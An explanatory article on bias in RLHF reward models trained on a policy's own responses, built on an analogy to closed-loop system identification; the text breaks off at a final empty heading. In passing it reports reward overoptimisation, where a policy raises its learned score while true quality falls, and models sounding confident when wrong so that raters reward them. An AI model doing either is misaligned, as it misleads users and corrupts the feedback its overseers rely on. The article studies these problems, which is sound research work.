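# Bias in reward models learned from data generated by the agent's own policy

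## What does it mean for a policy to generate its own reward data?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's responses by estimating how highly people, or another AI system standing in for them, would rate them. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward modeling as converting guidelines that exist only in words into a statistical model. Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. For a chatbot, the policy is the chatbot itself.

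Policies usually generate their own reward data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains the policy to score well on it. The policy usually writes the responses that people judge, so training can form a loop in which the reward model learns from the judgements, the policy learns from the reward model, and the policy then writes new responses to be judged. Control engineers often have to study a machine while a controller is steering it, and they have known since at least the 1970s that some standard estimation methods fail on data from such a loop.

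### The training loop

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a single round of RLHF in the form most of the literature uses. The round starts with a policy π₀, a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt x, π₀ generates two responses, y₀ and y₁, and a rater marks the better one. A few thousand such comparisons make a small dataset.

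To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(rater prefers y₀ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

Here R(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The worse response can still win, which allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes. The predictions depend only on the gap between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them.

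Fitting the reward model means choosing R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

L(R) = − Σ log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred, y⁻ is the other one, σ is the logistic function, and the sum runs over all comparisons. If the reward model puts the preferred response two points ahead, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the same response two points behind, the comparison adds 2.13.

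With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to maximise

J(π) = average of [ R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The average is over prompts x and responses y that π itself produces. The second term penalizes π for drifting from the starting policy. Averaged over π's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the penalty's weight. Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001. With that value, a response that the new policy gives a hundred times as often as the starting policy incurs a penalty of less than 0.0005 points of reward, so the penalty constrains the new policy only weakly.

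The two objectives average over different sets of responses. The loss L rewards accuracy on the responses in the dataset, regardless of their source. The objective J uses the reward model's scores on the responses the current policy generates, which change as the policy is trained.

### Fitting the reward model once, or again and again

In the simplest version, developers go through these steps once. All the comparisons come from π₀, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the responses used to train the reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that the initial model's outputs earn low rewards, which leaves the reward model with little evidence about very good responses, so errors are especially likely there. Further training can then raise the score while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

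The common answer is to collect new labels through online RLHF, also called iterated RLHF. The current policy writes new responses, raters label them, and developers retrain the reward model before training the policy further. In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, round k begins with the policy from round k − 1 generating pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Other versions update far more often. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one that adds a single comparison to a growing dataset in each iteration. The practice is well established, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits Anthropic's Claude project and Meta's LLaMA-2 project with demonstrating that it can improve a model significantly.

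When developers retrain the reward model, they can use only the latest batch of comparisons, pool all the batches, or sample from each round to keep the dataset at a constant size. This choice changes what "the policy's own data" means. If they pool four batches of equal size, the most recent policy wrote only a quarter of the responses, and the reward model is trained on responses from a mixture of policies, some of which no longer exist.

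In both versions, the policy supplies the data for its own reward, but only online RLHF creates a feedback loop. When developers fit the reward model once, π₀ is complete before raters see any responses, so their labels can't affect which responses they see. In online RLHF, the first round of labels shapes the reward model, which shapes the policy that generates responses for the second round. A rater's mistake in an early comparison can therefore affect which responses raters see later.

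There is some evidence that a reward model trained on a policy's own data becomes specific to that policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained online alongside one policy may fail when developers use it to train a completely new one. The reward model may have been good enough for the behavior the first policy produced during training but poor for other behavior.

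### The dilemma of joint training

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the resulting dilemma. A reward model trained on offline data, meaning data collected beforehand, is likely to misgeneralise because the policy will produce responses unlike those in the data. If developers instead gather feedback on the policy's own samples as it learns, the system becomes prone to "auto-induced distributional shift", in which the learner changes the distribution of its own data. Features of responses that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they are hard to correct through feedback once the policy has stopped producing diverse alternatives.

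Suppose the reward model overrates a confident tone and underrates short answers. The policy will soon write confidently and at length. Raters will then see many confident answers, including bad ones, and their labels can correct the overrating of confidence. The underrating of short answers is harder to correct because the policy now produces hardly any for raters to label.

In their survey, Casper and colleagues based this argument on earlier papers and ran no experiment of their own. They classed the problem as "tractable", meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF, whereas "fundamental" problems would require another approach. They also discuss when developers should collect fresh labels. Doing so too often wastes information in the existing labels, but waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

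The dilemma is about which responses get labels. Control engineers worry about this too, and also about errors in the labels themselves.

### The control engineer's picture

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts optimal control among the fields from which RLHF grew, so the comparison has some historical basis. In a heated room, the room is the plant, the system that a controller acts on and whose behaviour an engineer wants to estimate. The heater's power is the input, and the temperature is the output. Draughts and weather are the disturbance, which is anything other than the input that changes the output. The thermostat is the controller, and its dial setting is the reference signal, which comes from outside and specifies the temperature somebody wants.

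A heater on a timer runs in open loop because its power does not depend on the temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by making the heater's power, which is the system's input, depend on earlier temperatures, which are its outputs. A control textbook from Caltech defines a closed loop as systems interconnected in a cycle, and an open loop as what remains when that cycle is broken.

System identification is the craft of estimating a plant from records of its input and output. Open loop would be the easier setting for it, but engineers often cannot have it. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, explain that safety or production often forbids removing the controller for an experiment, and that in economic and biological systems the feedback may be part of the thing under study. The arrangement itself takes two equations. Enqvist, in *Modeling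 and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a set of lectures from Linköping University, writes them in a general form, which reduces in the simplest case to

y = G u + v

u = r − F y

where y is the output, u the input, v the disturbance and r the reference signal. G describes the plant and F the controller. In real systems G and F have memory and delays, but plain numbers are enough to show the point. Substituting the first equation into the second gives u = (r − F v) / (1 + G F). The input contains a piece of the disturbance. When a draught cools the room, the thermostat turns the heater up, and an engineer who looks only at power and temperature sees more heating go together with a colder room.

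Enqvist names two difficulties caused by closing the loop. The input becomes correlated with the disturbance, so several methods that work in open loop give biased estimates. A closed-loop experiment may also provide less information about the plant, sometimes so little that no unique estimate exists.

Bias differs from variance, and some bias disappears with more data. A person who steps on a bathroom scale repeatedly gets slightly different readings. This scatter is variance, and averaging reduces it, so the average of a hundred readings varies about a tenth as much as a single one. If the scale sits on a thick carpet and reads 2 kg too low every time, more weighings make the average steadier, but it settles 2 kg below the true weight. This is asymptotic bias, an error that remains however much data one collects. An estimator without it is consistent, meaning that it settles on the truth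 as the data grow. A consistent estimator can still be biased in any finite sample. If only the first reading of the day is 2 kg off, the bias in the average is 200 grams after ten readings and 2 grams after a thousand.

### A table of correspondences, to be tested

The heated room and the RLHF loop seem to have matching parts. Several of these appear in Casper and colleagues' formula for data collection, which defines feedback as a function of the human, an example drawn from the policy, and random noise. The table lists the parts that seem to match and the assumptions behind each pairing.

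| Control engineering | Heated room | Reward modelling | What the match assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | Human judgement | Judgement stays the same while the policy changes |
| Input | Heater power | Response | The reward model receives everything in the response that moved the rater |
| Output | Temperature | Label | A choice between two responses can play the part of a measured quantity |
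| Disturbance | Draughts, weather | Label noise | Noise in old labels has something in common with noise in new ones |
| Controller | Thermostat | Policy | The policy reacts to labels, if only through training |
| Outside signal | Dial setting | Sampling randomness | The randomness is independent of the noise and varies the responses enough |

This comparison is a hypothesis, and some of it already looks strained. A thermostat responds to the current temperature, but a policy has no access to the label on the response it is writing, and earlier labels affect it only after retraining. A room also stays cold for a while after a draught, while the response to a new prompt doesn't depend on the previous answer. The hypothesis depends most on treating rater error as the disturbance. If raters' errors are unrelated from one label to the next, a policy can react to every past error without its responses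 being correlated with the new ones, and the bias that engineers find in feedback systems may not arise.

A reward model trained on responses from the policy it scores can go wrong for at least five reasons, which need different remedies.

- **Noise correlated with the policy.** The disturbance in the labels also influences which responses the policy produces. Economists call this endogeneity, and it makes ordinary regression inconsistent.
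- **Too little variation in the data.** If the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, many reward models fit the labels equally well and nothing in the data can choose between them. Engineers say that such data lack excitation.
- **A misspecified reward model whose data shift.** When the true judgement lies outside the family of functions that developers are fitting, the best available approximation depends on which responses are in the dataset, and the policy keeps changing those.
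- **Small-sample effects of adaptive sampling.** A policy that drops a kind of response after a few unlucky labels leaves the low estimate standing. This error fades if sampling of every kind continues.
- **A policy that changes the source of the labels.** Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that raters may reward them for it. The labels then record what raters really thought, but the policy had a hand in making them think it.

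## Why does identifying a system under control give wrong answers?

Correlation between the noise and the input is the error that control engineers know best, and the heated room is enough to produce it. With a plain number b for the plant G and another, k, for the controller F, the loop's two equations become

y = b·u + v

u = r − k·y

Let r and v be independent and vary around zero, with variances σr² and σv². An engineer who has records of u and y and wants to know b would naturally plot one against the other and fit a straight line. With plenty of data, the slope of that line is the covariance of y and u divided by the variance of u. The input is again (r − k·v) / (1 + k·b), which makes the output

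y = (b·r + v) / (1 + k·b)

and therefore

slope = (b·σr² − k·σv²) / (σr² + k²·σv²)

The number of observations does not appear in this formula, so the bias is asymptotic. It vanishes only if there is no disturbance or the thermostat does not react to it. With b = 2, k = 0.5 and σv² = 1, the results are:

| Variance of the outside signal, σr² | Fitted slope (true value: 2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
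| 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1.99 |

If nobody touches the dial, the engineer concludes that the heater cools the room, and if someone moves it a little, the heater seems to have no effect. The estimated slope is a weighted average of b and −1/k, with weights σr² and k²·σv², so it approaches b only as the outside signal comes to dominate the input.

The value −1/k describes the controller. When r is zero, the thermostat always sets u = −0.5·y, so every recorded point lies exactly on that line, and solving for y gives y = −2·u. The slope would be the same if the heater were five times as powerful.

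Gustavsson and colleagues give a version of this case that allows for memory and delays in Example 2.1 of their paper. Their loop has a plant, noise and feedback, but no outside signal. They state that correlation analysis and spectral analysis, which do not require causes to come before effects, return the inverse of the feedback in this loop. Such failures had led to what they call "some confusion" about whether closed-loop identification could work at all.

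Spectral analysis estimates a plant one frequency at a time, and at each frequency it amounts to a regression of output on input. Enqvist gives the limit it approaches on closed-loop data, which should read

(G·Φr − F*·Φv) / (Φr + |F|²·Φv)

Here Φr and Φv are the power of the outside signal and of the disturbance at the given frequency, and F* is the complex conjugate of F. Substituting b for G and k for F gives the slope derived above. Enqvist's slide has a minus sign in the denominator, but his expression for the power of the input requires a plus.

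Estimates from closed-loop data can look precise even when they are wrong. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students receive 10,000 measurements from a closed loop and can compare their estimates with the true plant. At fine frequency resolution, spectral analysis produces a peak near 1 radian per second that the plant does not have. The confidence intervals around this false peak are narrow because they measure random scatter, not bias.

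### Three ways to use the records

Gustavsson and colleagues distinguished three approaches to closed-loop data that lecturers still teach. The direct approach uses the records of u and y as if they came from an open-loop experiment. It requires no knowledge of the controller and no record of the outside signal. The straight-line fit above is a crude version of this approach, and it fails in that loop.

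The indirect approach first estimates how y depends on r, which is an ordinary open-loop problem because r is independent of the disturbance. In the room with b = 2 and k = 0.5, the slope of y on r is b/(1 + k·b) = 1. The engineer then uses the known k to recover b = 1/(1 − 0.5·1) = 2. This method requires a record of r and an accurate description of the controller. If the engineer believed that k was 0.4, the estimate of b would be 1.67. Real controllers often depart from their equations, for instance when a heater is already at full power and cannot respond to a further drop in temperature. Enqvist lists such saturation among the errors that damage an indirect estimate.

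In the joint input-output approach, the engineer treats both u and y as outputs of the loop and estimates how each responds to r. The slope of u on r is 0.5 and the slope of y on r is 1, so their ratio gives b = 2 without any knowledge of k. In the two-stage method, the engineer first predicts the input from r alone, which gives û = 0.5·r and removes the disturbance's contribution to the input. The engineer then regresses y on û, which gives a slope of 2. Economists would call r an instrumental variable. Van den Hof, Schrama and Bosgra (1992), in *An indirect method for transfer function estimation from closed loop data*, presented a method of this family that is consistent even when the engineer's model of the noise is inaccurate.

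Some joint methods need no record of r. They model u and y together as a system driven by noise. Pelckmans (2010) notes in *System Identification, Lecture 8* that these methods can identify the controller as well as the plant. He says their drawback is heavy computation, and that the direct approach is the simplest of the three to compute.

### How a delay can rescue the direct approach

The direct approach fails in the room above because the thermostat reacts to a draught at the same instant as the draught changes the temperature. Heaters take time to warm a room. Suppose the power at one step affects the temperature at the next:

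y(t) = b·u(t−1) + v(t)

u(t) = r(t) − k·y(t)

Suppose also that each draught is unrelated to earlier ones. The input u(t−1) then depends on every draught up to time t−1, but it cannot depend on v(t), which has not happened yet. Regressing y(t) on u(t−1) therefore gives the right b, even without an outside signal in this simple loop. The input is still correlated with past draughts, but this does not bias the estimate, because the part of y(t) that the regression leaves unexplained contains only the new one.

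Draughts tend to linger, however. Let v(t) = e(t) + 0.5·e(t−1), so that half of each new draught e is still in the room one step later. By then the thermostat has reacted to it, so the input and the disturbance are correlated again. Suppose b = 2 and the thermostat is gentler, with k = 0.25, because a delayed loop with k = 0.5 would never settle. The regression's estimate of b then converges to 1.91 if r and e have equal variances, and to 1.36 if r has a tenth of the variance of e.

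The prediction-error method deals with this by modelling the noise along with the plant. The engineer chooses a plant model G and a noise model H that together predict each output as accurately as possible from everything recorded before it. In the example, the noise model is the rule that half of a draught carries over. The method uses the error in its last prediction as an estimate of e(t−1) and adds half of it to the next prediction. The remaining error is e(t), which the controller has not yet had a chance to react to.

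So the direct method is consistent under three conditions:

- **There is a delay in the loop.** Gustavsson and colleagues prove their result for a delay in either the plant or the controller. If the delay is in the plant, the model must include it too.
- **The data are informative.** An outside signal with enough variation can ensure this. Without one, different combinations of plant and noise model may predict the output equally well.
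- **The models can describe the truth.** This applies to the noise model as much as to the plant model.

Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) puts the common approaches into a single prediction-error framework and compares how their estimates behave as data accumulate. Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein restate its conditions for consistency in *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures* (2018). The outside signal must vary enough, and the noise must average zero and be uncorrelated with that signal. The noise model must also be stable and have a stable inverse, so that one can recover the fresh disturbances from the recorded ones.

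### What a wrong noise model costs

In open loop, an engineer can use a wrong noise model and still estimate the plant consistently. In closed loop the error spreads from the noise model to the plant model. Enqvist gives the size of the resulting bias B at each frequency, for plant and noise models with separate parameters:

|B|² = (λ/Φu) · (Φue/Φu) · |H₀ − H|²

Here λ is the variance of the fresh noise e, Φu is the power of the input, and Φue is the part of that power that comes from the disturbance through the controller. H₀ is the true noise model, and H is the noise model in use.

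Because the factors multiply, the bias is small if any one of them is small. The first is the noise relative to the input, which a strong input reduces. The second is the share of the input that comes from feedback. It is zero in open loop, so a wrong noise model does no harm there, and a larger outside signal reduces it in closed loop. The third is the error in the noise model. *Virtual Closed Loop Identification* (Agüero, Goodwin and Van den Hof, 2008) gives a more general expression for the bias that also covers nonlinear controllers.

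They also ran 300 simulations of the problem, with 10,000 data points in each. The plant had only two parameters, but the noise required a fourth-order model. Direct estimates without a noise model were biased. Raising the order of the noise model reduced the bias, but only the fourth-order model removed it. A nearly correct noise model can therefore bias the estimate of even a simple plant.

The Linköping exercise illustrates the same point on a single dataset. A model with the correct number of plant parameters but no noise model was very different from the true system. Adding a noise model of the correct order brought the estimate very close to the true system. The two-stage method was accurate even without a noise model in its second stage.

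Engineers rarely know the correct order in advance. One remedy is to fit a model with far more parameters than the plant needs, so that it can absorb almost any noise, and then simplify it. In the exercise, models with 50 to 100 poles captured some of the plant's behaviour but were quite noisy, and reducing their order improved them significantly. Another remedy, from *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999), is to choose a form of noise model that prevents the bias.

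Agüero and colleagues' own method relies instead on the engineer's guess at the controller. The bias stays small if either that guess or the noise model is close to the truth. In their simulation, a rough guess that was right at the frequencies that mattered gave a small bias without any noise model.

### The price in variance

Indirect and joint methods avoid the noise-model problem by using only the variation that comes from the outside signal, so they can be less precise. In the room without a delay, with 1,000 observations and an outside signal of variance σr² = 1, the two-stage estimate is centered on the true value of 2 with a standard error of about 0.06. The simple regression has a smaller standard error, about 0.05, but its estimate is centered on about 1.2. If σr² falls to 0.01, the standard error of the two-stage estimate grows to about 0.6.

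Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, derived the corresponding formula for plants with memory:

variance of the plant estimate ≈ (n/N) · Φv/Φur

Here n is the order of the model, N is the number of observations, and Φur is the part of the input's power that comes from the outside signal. Input power that comes from the disturbance through the controller does not improve precision. An engineer who knew the noise model in advance could benefit from all of the input's power, but the authors call that case unrealistic.

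The formula is the same for the direct method and for the indirect methods they studied, including the two-stage method. This seems to conflict with Enqvist, who lists higher variance as a typical drawback of the indirect and joint approaches. The results differ because Gevers and colleagues let both the model order and the amount of data grow without limit, which they acknowledge may hide differences between the methods. Forssell's thesis *Properties and Usage of Closed-loop Identification Methods* found that indirect and joint methods are no more accurate than the direct method.

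The choice therefore depends on whether the engineer trusts the noise model. The direct method is the most precise when the noise model can describe the real noise. Fixing the noise model at a wrong value would bias a direct estimate, but indirect methods would still have the variance given by Gevers and colleagues' formula.

### When feedback makes a better experiment

Engineers sometimes have good reason to leave the controller on even when they could switch it off. Gevers and colleagues' formulas favour open loop when both experiments have the same input power. But Gustavsson and colleagues argued in 1976 that equal input power is often the wrong basis for comparison, because safety and production usually limit how far the output may stray. In a factory, for example, extra valve movement is easier to tolerate than variation that spoils the product.

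For a first-order plant with a limit on the variance of its output, one optimal experiment uses the controller that holds the output as steady as possible and adds random noise to the input. Another alternates between two controllers, using each for half of the time. Except in a degenerate case, no open-loop input is as informative. When the limit is on the input of a simplified plant instead, open loop does as well as feedback.

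When the output's variation is limited, feedback leaves room for a larger test signal. Suppose a room's temperature may vary by only one degree. Without a thermostat, draughts cause much of the permitted variation. A good thermostat cancels most of their effect, so deliberate tests can vary the temperature more. Gustavsson and colleagues' rule of thumb is to reduce the output variance as far as possible with feedback, then add a test signal until the variance reaches the permitted level. They acknowledged that the ideal controller depends on the plant, which the engineer is still trying to identify, so in practice the design has to start from a rough model.

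They proved the result only for first-order plants, but thought it plausibly held more generally. Agüero and colleagues cite later work showing that, for a general class of systems with a limit on output power, the best experiment must be closed-loop.

Gustavsson and colleagues also reported a test on the supertanker *Sea Swift* that estimated how the ship's heading responds to its rudder. One experiment ran in open loop for 78 minutes. The other ran in closed loop for 59 minutes, under a simple controller and with an extra disturbance added to the rudder. The closed-loop run was shorter and had about a quarter of the variance in heading, yet the two models were similar and about equally accurate. This single comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the input variance was about four times as large in closed loop, but it shows that useful identification was possible while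 the ship kept close to its course.

The best experiment also depends on what the model is for. Gevers and colleagues report that a closed-loop experiment minimises the variance of a new controller if its design uses both the plant model and the noise model, and that an open-loop experiment is best if the design uses only the plant model. But Forssell's later thesis, *Closed-loop Identification*, argues that repeating identification experiments with the current controller in the loop is suboptimal, and derives a better controller and outside signal for cases where both input and output variance are limited.

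### Neural networks trained on closed-loop data

A more flexible model of the plant does not by itself remove the bias. Suppose a neural network is trained on records from the room without a delay, to minimize squared error when predicting temperature from heater power. Its predictions will approach the average temperature at each level of power. If r and v are normally distributed with equal variances, those averages lie on the same straight line, with slope 1.2. Flexibility helps when it lets the model account for the noise, for example when the loop has a delay and the model can use past inputs and outputs.

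Lippi (2026) argues in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* that networks trained on closed-loop data absorb the correlation between the controller and the noise. Among recent remedies, Lippi cites *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni et al., 2025), whose method considers only models that the known controller would stabilise. Like the classical indirect approach, methods of this kind use knowledge of the controller to reduce the bias.

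Lippi's experiment simulates a joint that becomes stiffer as it moves further from its resting position. A conventional controller made the joint follow a small wave for 150 steps, and a network with eight hidden units then learned from the part of the movement that the basic model did not explain. To measure the bias, Lippi divided the correlation between the network's output and the controller's signal by the correlation between that output and the outside reference. The result was 0.041, which Lippi takes as confirmation that the network had learned artefacts of the loop.

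The number is weak evidence for that conclusion. No correlation can exceed 1, so the network's correlation with the controller's signal was at most about 0.041, which corresponds to less than 0.2% of the variance of the network's output. Classical theory also gives little reason to expect a large bias, because the simulation draws new noise at each step and that noise affects the joint only after the controller has acted. The input therefore cannot contain the noise in the value the network is trained to predict.

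The failure was much larger when Lippi froze the network and used it to help the joint follow bigger movements. The system diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12 with the frozen network and 0.004 with one that kept learning. Lippi then tried an identification method that removed the noise-related part of the model, but the result, once frozen, still distorted the size of the movement by 48%. Removing the correlation between noise and input could not help, because the calibration data contained almost none of the stiffening that occurs in larger movements. At the largest position in the calibration wave, the stiffening term was only about 0.004, compared with a linear term of 0.315.

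## Do reward models suffer the same bias?

The slope estimated in the heated room is wrong because the same draught affects both the temperature and the heater's power. A reward model would go wrong in the same way if something that affects a rater's label also affected the response that rater sees. Whether this happens depends on how long the noise in the labels lasts. A misclick affects only one label, but a rater's taste or generosity affects every label that person gives, so a policy can adapt to it.

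### Noise that is new with every label

Suppose raters give each response a numerical rating,

y(t) = b·x(t) + e(t)

where x(t) is a feature of the response, such as its length relative to the average, b is the value raters place on that feature, and e(t) is the rater's error. The policy's choice of x(t) may depend on all earlier responses and ratings. The only requirement is that e(t) averages zero whatever happened before, including the choice of x(t). The fitted slope then misses the truth by

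b̂ − b = Σ x(t)·e(t) / Σ x(t)²

The response already exists when the rater makes the error e(t), so each term in the numerator averages zero given the past. A running sum of such terms is called a martingale. A gambler's winnings in a fair coin-tossing game are one example. The gambler may change the stake after every toss, but no choice of stakes makes a fair game profitable on average. Here the policy sets the stakes x(t), and the raters' errors are the tosses. If the errors have variance 1, the numerator typically grows like √(Σ x(t)²), so the error in the slope shrinks like 1/√(Σ x(t)²).

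The delayed thermostat was unbiased for the same reason, and online RLHF also has a built-in delay. A chance error in a first-round label may lead the policy to write longer answers in the second round. But the second-round raters make new errors that are independent of the first, and their labels move the estimate back towards the true value.

Most reward models learn from choices instead of ratings, but the same argument applies. The error is now the recorded choice, written as 1 or 0, minus its true probability, and it still averages zero given the past. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. The martingale argument extends this result to cases where the policy uses earlier labels to decide which responses raters compare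 next, provided that the responses keep varying enough.

With several features, "enough" needs a definition. Let φ(t) be the list of features of response t, and add up the matrices φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ. The largest eigenvalue of the sum, λmax, measures the total variation in the direction where the responses have varied most. The smallest, λmin, does the same for the direction where they have varied least. According to Hu and Ljung, in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, engineers in the 1970s generally believed that it was sufficient for λmin to grow without limit. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, found that least squares needs slightly more:

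λmin → ∞ and log λmax / λmin → 0

This condition is lenient. Suppose a policy keeps varying the length of its answers but varies their humour less and less. If the variance in humour at response t is 1/√t, the total after a million responses is about 2,000, while the logarithm of λmax is only about 14, and the ratio of the logarithm to the total keeps falling. If the variance is 1/t, the total is also about 14, so the ratio settles near 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees the right answer.

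Hu and Ljung also asked how much the noise may depart from freshness. They split it into a fresh part and an arbitrary disturbance δ(t). For noise without extreme outliers, their bound is

squared error ≤ constant × (log λmax + Σ δ(t)²) / λmin

In one of their simulations, the disturbance is 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is only 31 of the first 1,000 steps, and zero otherwise. The estimates still converge. In another, the disturbance is 1 at every step, and the estimates converge only because the input keeps growing. A reward model's inputs are responses, which cannot grow without limit. If they vary by ordinary amounts, a disturbance that affects every label adds to Σ δ(t)² as fast as the data add to λmin, and the bound stops shrinking. The estimate may still be unbiased, because a lasting disturbance causes bias only if it is correlated with the input.

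### Noise that stays with the user

Users can supply that correlation when they differ in lasting ways and the policy adapts to them. Suppose a chatbot asks for a rating after each answer, and some users are more generous than others. Let

rating = b·x + c + noise

x = c + d

where x is the length of the answer, c is the user's generosity, and d is all other variation in length. All three are relative to their averages, and c and d are independent with variance 1. Nobody cares about length, so b = 0. But generous users write long, friendly messages, and the policy replies to them at greater length. The reward model receives the latest prompt and the response, but not the earlier conversation that would reveal the user's generosity.

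A regression of rating on length finds

slope = b + Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(d)) = 0 + 1/2 = 0.5

Each extra unit of length appears to add half a point. A million more ratings would make this estimate more precise but leave it at 0.5. A policy trained on this reward model would write longer answers for everyone, even though users wouldn't like them any better.

Generosity has the same role here as the draught in the room example, and the formula has the same structure as the slope for the room without a delay. A delay does not help in this case because generosity does not go away. The policy can learn about it from one message and react to it in the next, while it is still affecting the ratings.

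The numbers are invented, and the size of the bias in a real system would depend on how strongly the policy reacts to lasting traits of its users. More variation in length from other sources would reduce the bias. For example, if d had variance 9, the slope would be 0.1. A reward model that received c as an input could avoid the bias, because a regression on both x and c gives length a slope of zero.

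### What a paired comparison cancels

The usual format of preference data protects against this error. Show the same user two responses, with lengths x₁ = c + d₁ and x₂ = c + d₂. Subtracting one rating from the other gives

rating₁ − rating₂ = b·(x₁ − x₂) + (noise₁ − noise₂)

and x₁ − x₂ is just d₁ − d₂. Generosity has dropped out of both differences, so the regression correctly finds zero. Economists call this differencing, and they use it to remove fixed traits by comparing people with themselves. The Bradley-Terry model has the same protection, because it uses only the gap between rewards.

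Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that the effect of a prompt's topic cancels in the same way if it is the same for every answer, but they doubt that prompts often have such simple effects. For example, the value of being concise depends on the type of task, because the best length for a summary differs from the best length for creative writing.

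Thumbs-up buttons don't offer this protection, because they collect one rating per response and that rating still includes the user's generosity. Subtracting one rating from another removes the generosity only if the same user gave both. With two different users, the ratings differ by c₁ − c₂ plus noise, and the lengths differ by c₁ − c₂ + d₁ − d₂. The covariance of these differences is 2 and the variance of the length difference is 4, so the slope is again 0.5.

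### When users value different things

Pairing removes whatever a user adds to every response, but it leaves differences in how users value a feature. Suppose half of all users gain a point of reward for each unit of length and the other half lose a point, so that the average effect is zero. A regression on paired differences gives more weight to users whose two responses differ more in length. If the policy gives the first group pairs whose difference in length has variance 3, and the second group pairs whose difference has variance 1, the slope is

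(1·3 − 1·1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5

The bias arises because the policy gives a wider range of answer lengths to the people who like long answers, even if both groups receive answers of the same average length.

Disagreement among users causes another problem, even when the policy treats everyone alike. Suppose 70% of users prefer response A to response B by one point of reward, and 30% prefer B by three points. B is better on average, by 0.2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 73% of comparisons in the first group and 5% in the second, or 53% overall. A reward model fitted to one comparison per user will therefore rank A first, no matter how many users take part. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so strong preferences have less influence than their size justifies.

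Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many times each user would have to compare the same two options on the same task to fix this. They assume each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with a known scale. An obvious method is to estimate each user's utility gap between the options by maximum likelihood, cap the estimate to the possible range, and average over users. The number of repeats needed then grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. This is because, for a user whose true gap is already the largest possible, the cap lowers estimates that are too high by chance but leaves those that are too low.

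Their better methods need a number of repeats that grows only like log(1/Δ), and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. If A wins W of a user's d comparisons, one method estimates the gap as

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0

This estimate is still biased, but the bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the example with A and B, the average over users favours the wrong response with up to seven comparisons per user and the right one with eight or more. Few datasets have that many. Aiyer and Shao cite early data from LM Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. The data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user, and a user's votes may not all concern the same task and the same two models.

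Developers also have trouble detecting disagreement from the labels alone. If A wins 53% of comparisons, all users may be nearly indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong and opposite views. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator (a method that minimises an average loss over the data) can consistently estimate how much a reward gap varies between users. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues, that developers cannot identify hidden types of rater from pairwise choices and need rankings of three or more responses. Aiyer and Shao's methods avoid this obstacle by using records of which comparisons came from the same user.

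Raters differ in care as well as in taste. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, represent this with a factor s that multiplies the reward gap:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]))

When two responses differ in reward by one point, a rater with s = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a rater with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A rater with a negative s tends to prefer the worse response. Subtracting one reward from the other does not remove s. If careful raters mostly judge computer code and careless ones mostly judge poems, an ordinary reward model will score code as varying more in quality than poems.

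To correct for this, they estimate the rewards together with each rater's reliability, s, which depends on recorded facts about the rater. The loss is convex in either set of parameters when the other is fixed, but not in both at once, so the algorithm updates them in turn. Part of the formula for s must be known in advance, because doubling every s and halving every reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The method can correct only for rater traits that developers have recorded.

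### Users who write their own prompts

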